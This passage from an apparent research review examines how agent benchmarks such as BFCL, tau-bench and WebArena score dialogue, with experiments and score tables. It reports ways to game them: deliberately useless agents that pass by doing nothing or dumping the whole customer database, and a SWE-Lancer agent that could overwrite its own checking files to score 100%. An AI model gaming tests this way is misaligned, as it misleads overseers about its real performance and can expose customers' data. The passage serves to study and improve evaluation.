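GPT-5.4 has the highest decision accuracy but the second-lowest BFCL score. Its lead is uncertain, since the top six models are within five points of each other and their margins of error overlap. The same six models' BFCL scores range from 33% to 59%, so BFCL scores must depend mostly on something other than decision accuracy.

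A second experiment shows that BFCL scores reward acting without asking. Liu and Han added a line to GPT-5.4's instructions telling it to act directly and not to ask. Its BFCL score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. On dialogues with a missing value, for example, the score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, although the model now tried to act on 22.8% of the incomplete requests instead of 11.4%. Its decision accuracy hardly changed (+1.1 points, interval −2.5 to +4.8), because it also acted on more of the complete requests. When Liu and Han told Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing, its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its BFCL score fell in three of the four categories.

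This experiment, like Jeon and Lee's test of a rule for volunteering contact details, compares versions of one system that differ in a single behaviour, but the effect here is far larger. The cause is the one Wen and colleagues identified in 2017, that the user cannot react. However, BFCL favours agents that act without checking, while corpus replay favours systems that give information before the user asks for it.

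The experiment covers one model in each direction, and no users judged the results. Some of GPT-5.4's questions were probably unnecessary, since it held back on a sixth of the complete requests. A user might find such questions tiresome, but would rarely consider the whole conversation a failure because of one.

BFCL's developers began checking the skipped turn but stopped eight days later. They said they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. Liu and Han have released their pairs, a program that scores them, and a list of 31 dialogues whose reference answers are wrong.

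### Letting the agent earn an answer

A benchmark can use prewritten answers without fixing the order of turns. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, removes a detail from a task and stores it with the question that should bring it out. For example, if the missing detail is that a list must be in descending order, the user replies "Sort it descending" only when the agent asks about the order. Every model gets the same answer to the same question, so the test is as repeatable as a replay. Its weak point is that it uses keywords to identify the agent's question, so an unusually worded question could fail to bring up the stored answer.

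In other benchmarks, a language model generates the user's wording. The simulated user in *ToolTurns* (2026) withholds details such as dates and locations until the agent asks for them. *TurnFlow* (2026) gives its simulated user a sequence of aims that determines when new facts come up, and lets the user react to the agent in between.

Such reactions are common in real conversations with agents. *PersonaForge* (2026) used a list of typical phrases to find corrections in users' messages. Users pointed out an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions, and 36.0% of the corrections came after the agent had used a tool. A script written in advance can't contain these corrections, because its writer doesn't know what the agent will get wrong.

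### What τ-bench checks

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024, avoids the fixed user by having a language model play the customer. The agent has a rulebook and tools for changing the company's database. The test scores the result, not the individual turns. Let D be the database at the end of the conversation, D* the database that the correct actions would have produced, O the set of texts that the user needed to hear, and T everything that the agent wrote to the user. The agent succeeds if

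D = D* and every text in O occurs in T.

Many tasks have no required text, so the test checks only the database. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports separate results for the two parts of the later version, τ²-bench, as a database rate and a communicate rate.

In an invented example, the user wants a cheap Italian restaurant, its address and its phone number, but no booking. The last column shows the result of applying the τ-bench rule to this task.

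| What the system does | Corpus success | τ-bench rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the area, then answers each question | may fail | pass |
| Gives the address, phone number and postcode at once | pass | pass |
| Gives the right details, but also books a table | pass | fail |
| Gives another restaurant's phone number | pass | fail |

τ-bench substantially improves on the MultiWOZ script. The result in the first row changes because the user can answer. The third changes because τ-bench compares the whole database, including records unrelated to the request. The wrong phone number fails because τ-bench checks for the actual text, whereas the MultiWOZ script accepts a placeholder.

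The second row stays the same, because an extra sentence in T can never remove a required text. τ-bench therefore removes one cause of the greedy bias, the fixed user, but not the other, the lack of a penalty for extra mentions. As in the toy calculation, a user who can react takes away most of the advantage of volunteering information. But an agent that buries the answer in a long list still gets the same score as one that just answers the question.

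*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps both checks for the airline and retail tasks and adds a telecom domain with a different rule. In the telecom tasks, the user has a simulated phone, and the agent has to guide them through steps such as switching off airplane mode. The task succeeds if the phone and the account end up in the right condition, for example with a working connection. The agent's messages earn no credit by themselves, so listing facts doesn't help it pass. But the rule also doesn't penalize unnecessary steps, so an agent that had the user try every remedy in turn could pass as long as the phone worked at the end.

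τ²-bench also allows requirements in ordinary language, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. This could catch an agent that reaches the right state without telling the user anything useful, if the task includes such a requirement and the program that judges it is reliable.

### Do people agree more with the newer score?

Researchers have also tested language models on MultiWOZ. A general model has not learnt to imitate the recorded clerks, so when the dialogues are replayed, its replies will probably fit the recorded conversation less often than those of a system trained on the clerks' replies.

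Acikgoz and colleagues collected human ratings of dialogues with simulated users on both benchmarks. The traditional score agreed with these ratings about equally well on MultiWOZ (0.40) and τ-bench (0.43), so τ-bench's stricter rule for actions hardly improved the agreement. The study was small enough to have missed a moderate improvement.

### Passing by doing nothing, or by listing everything

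*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two deliberately useless agents on the original τ-bench. One ends the conversation without doing anything, and the other outputs all the data in the database.

| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Agent based on GPT-4o | 35% | |

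The first agent passes because some requests are impossible. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and get a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no particular text, so an agent that never replies gets the same credit.

The second agent can pass the check on replies by listing everything. Zhu and colleagues say that this loophole inflates results by 40%, but almost all of that comes from tasks that the silent agent also passes. Listing adds 2 percentage points in the airline domain and 3.6 in retail, which is one task out of 50 and about four out of 115. Some of these tasks require a text as short as "4", which a long enough reply is likely to contain by chance.

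The loophole could be larger for a competent agent. Zhu and colleagues' listing agent never changes the database, so it fails every task that requires both a change and an answer. An agent that made the right changes and then listed everything might pass some of those tasks too. But it might also gain very little, because competent agents usually give the required answer anyway. To find out, someone would have to run the same agent with and without an instruction to volunteer information, as Liu and Han did with questions.

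In customer service, unrequested information can be harmful as well as tiresome. The airline database holds the records of 500 customers, and an agent that output all of it would reveal their travel plans to a stranger. The database check would not detect this, because the database would be unchanged.

WebArena, a test in which agents use copies of websites, shares part of this weakness. It searches the agent's answer for the correct text and ignores the rest. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and a fault in its language-model judge inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. WebArena shares only the counting of mentions with MultiWOZ, because it has no user who might have asked a question.

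The fault that lets the silent agent pass is only loosely related to the greedy bias. In both cases, the test leaves out part of good service, but the greedy system is rewarded for saying too much and the silent agent for saying nothing. Most of the other faults that Zhu and colleagues found in ten benchmarks are unrelated to volunteering information. For example, in SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files that checked its work and score 100%.

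### Corrections since 2025

Zhu and colleagues' checklist gave τ-bench credit for solvable tasks and verified answers, but later checks were less favourable. According to the *Benchmark* page of HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answers or contradictory rules. HAL offers a version with the other 26. A December 2025 notice on its *TAU-bench Airline* page announced the removal of one type of agent's results, because the examples in that agent's instructions included tasks from the test. Sierra's own project page, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 corrections to airline, retail and banking tasks, for faults including impossible constraints and wrong expected actions.

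Even after these corrections, about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, according to *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which translated and adapted the benchmark for Japanese. In some of these tasks, the user had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent had to guess which card the expected answer contained.

Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how τ-bench averaged its results. The scoring program treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical errors, retried up to three times, and left out any attempt that still failed. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline conversations with an empty reply but scored 93.3%. When they counted these errors as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The scores of the strongest models changed little.

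The table shows how much scores have changed since τ²-bench appeared. The GPT-4.1 scores come from Barres and colleagues, the GPT-5 scores from the UK AI Security Institute's test collection Inspect Evals, and the rest from Yano and colleagues.

| Model | Version of the test | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | τ²-bench, 2025 | 56% | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | Inspect Evals | 58.0% | 82.5% | 93.9% |
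| GPT-5.6 Sol | English, corrected average | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | English, corrected average | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese, corrected tasks and average | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese, corrected tasks and average | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the versions differ in their tasks, their language or the way they count errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scores almost nine points lower than the older GPT-5 on English telecom, which may be due more to differences in set-up than to the models.

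Faulty tasks also account for many of the remaining failures. When tested in English, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 13 of 18 attempts at the six airline tasks that Yano and colleagues later repaired, but only 6 of 123 attempts at the 41 tasks that needed no repair. About two thirds of its failures on these 47 tasks therefore came from the six faulty ones. It succeeded in 95% of its attempts at the sound tasks, so volunteering information could raise that score by at most five points.
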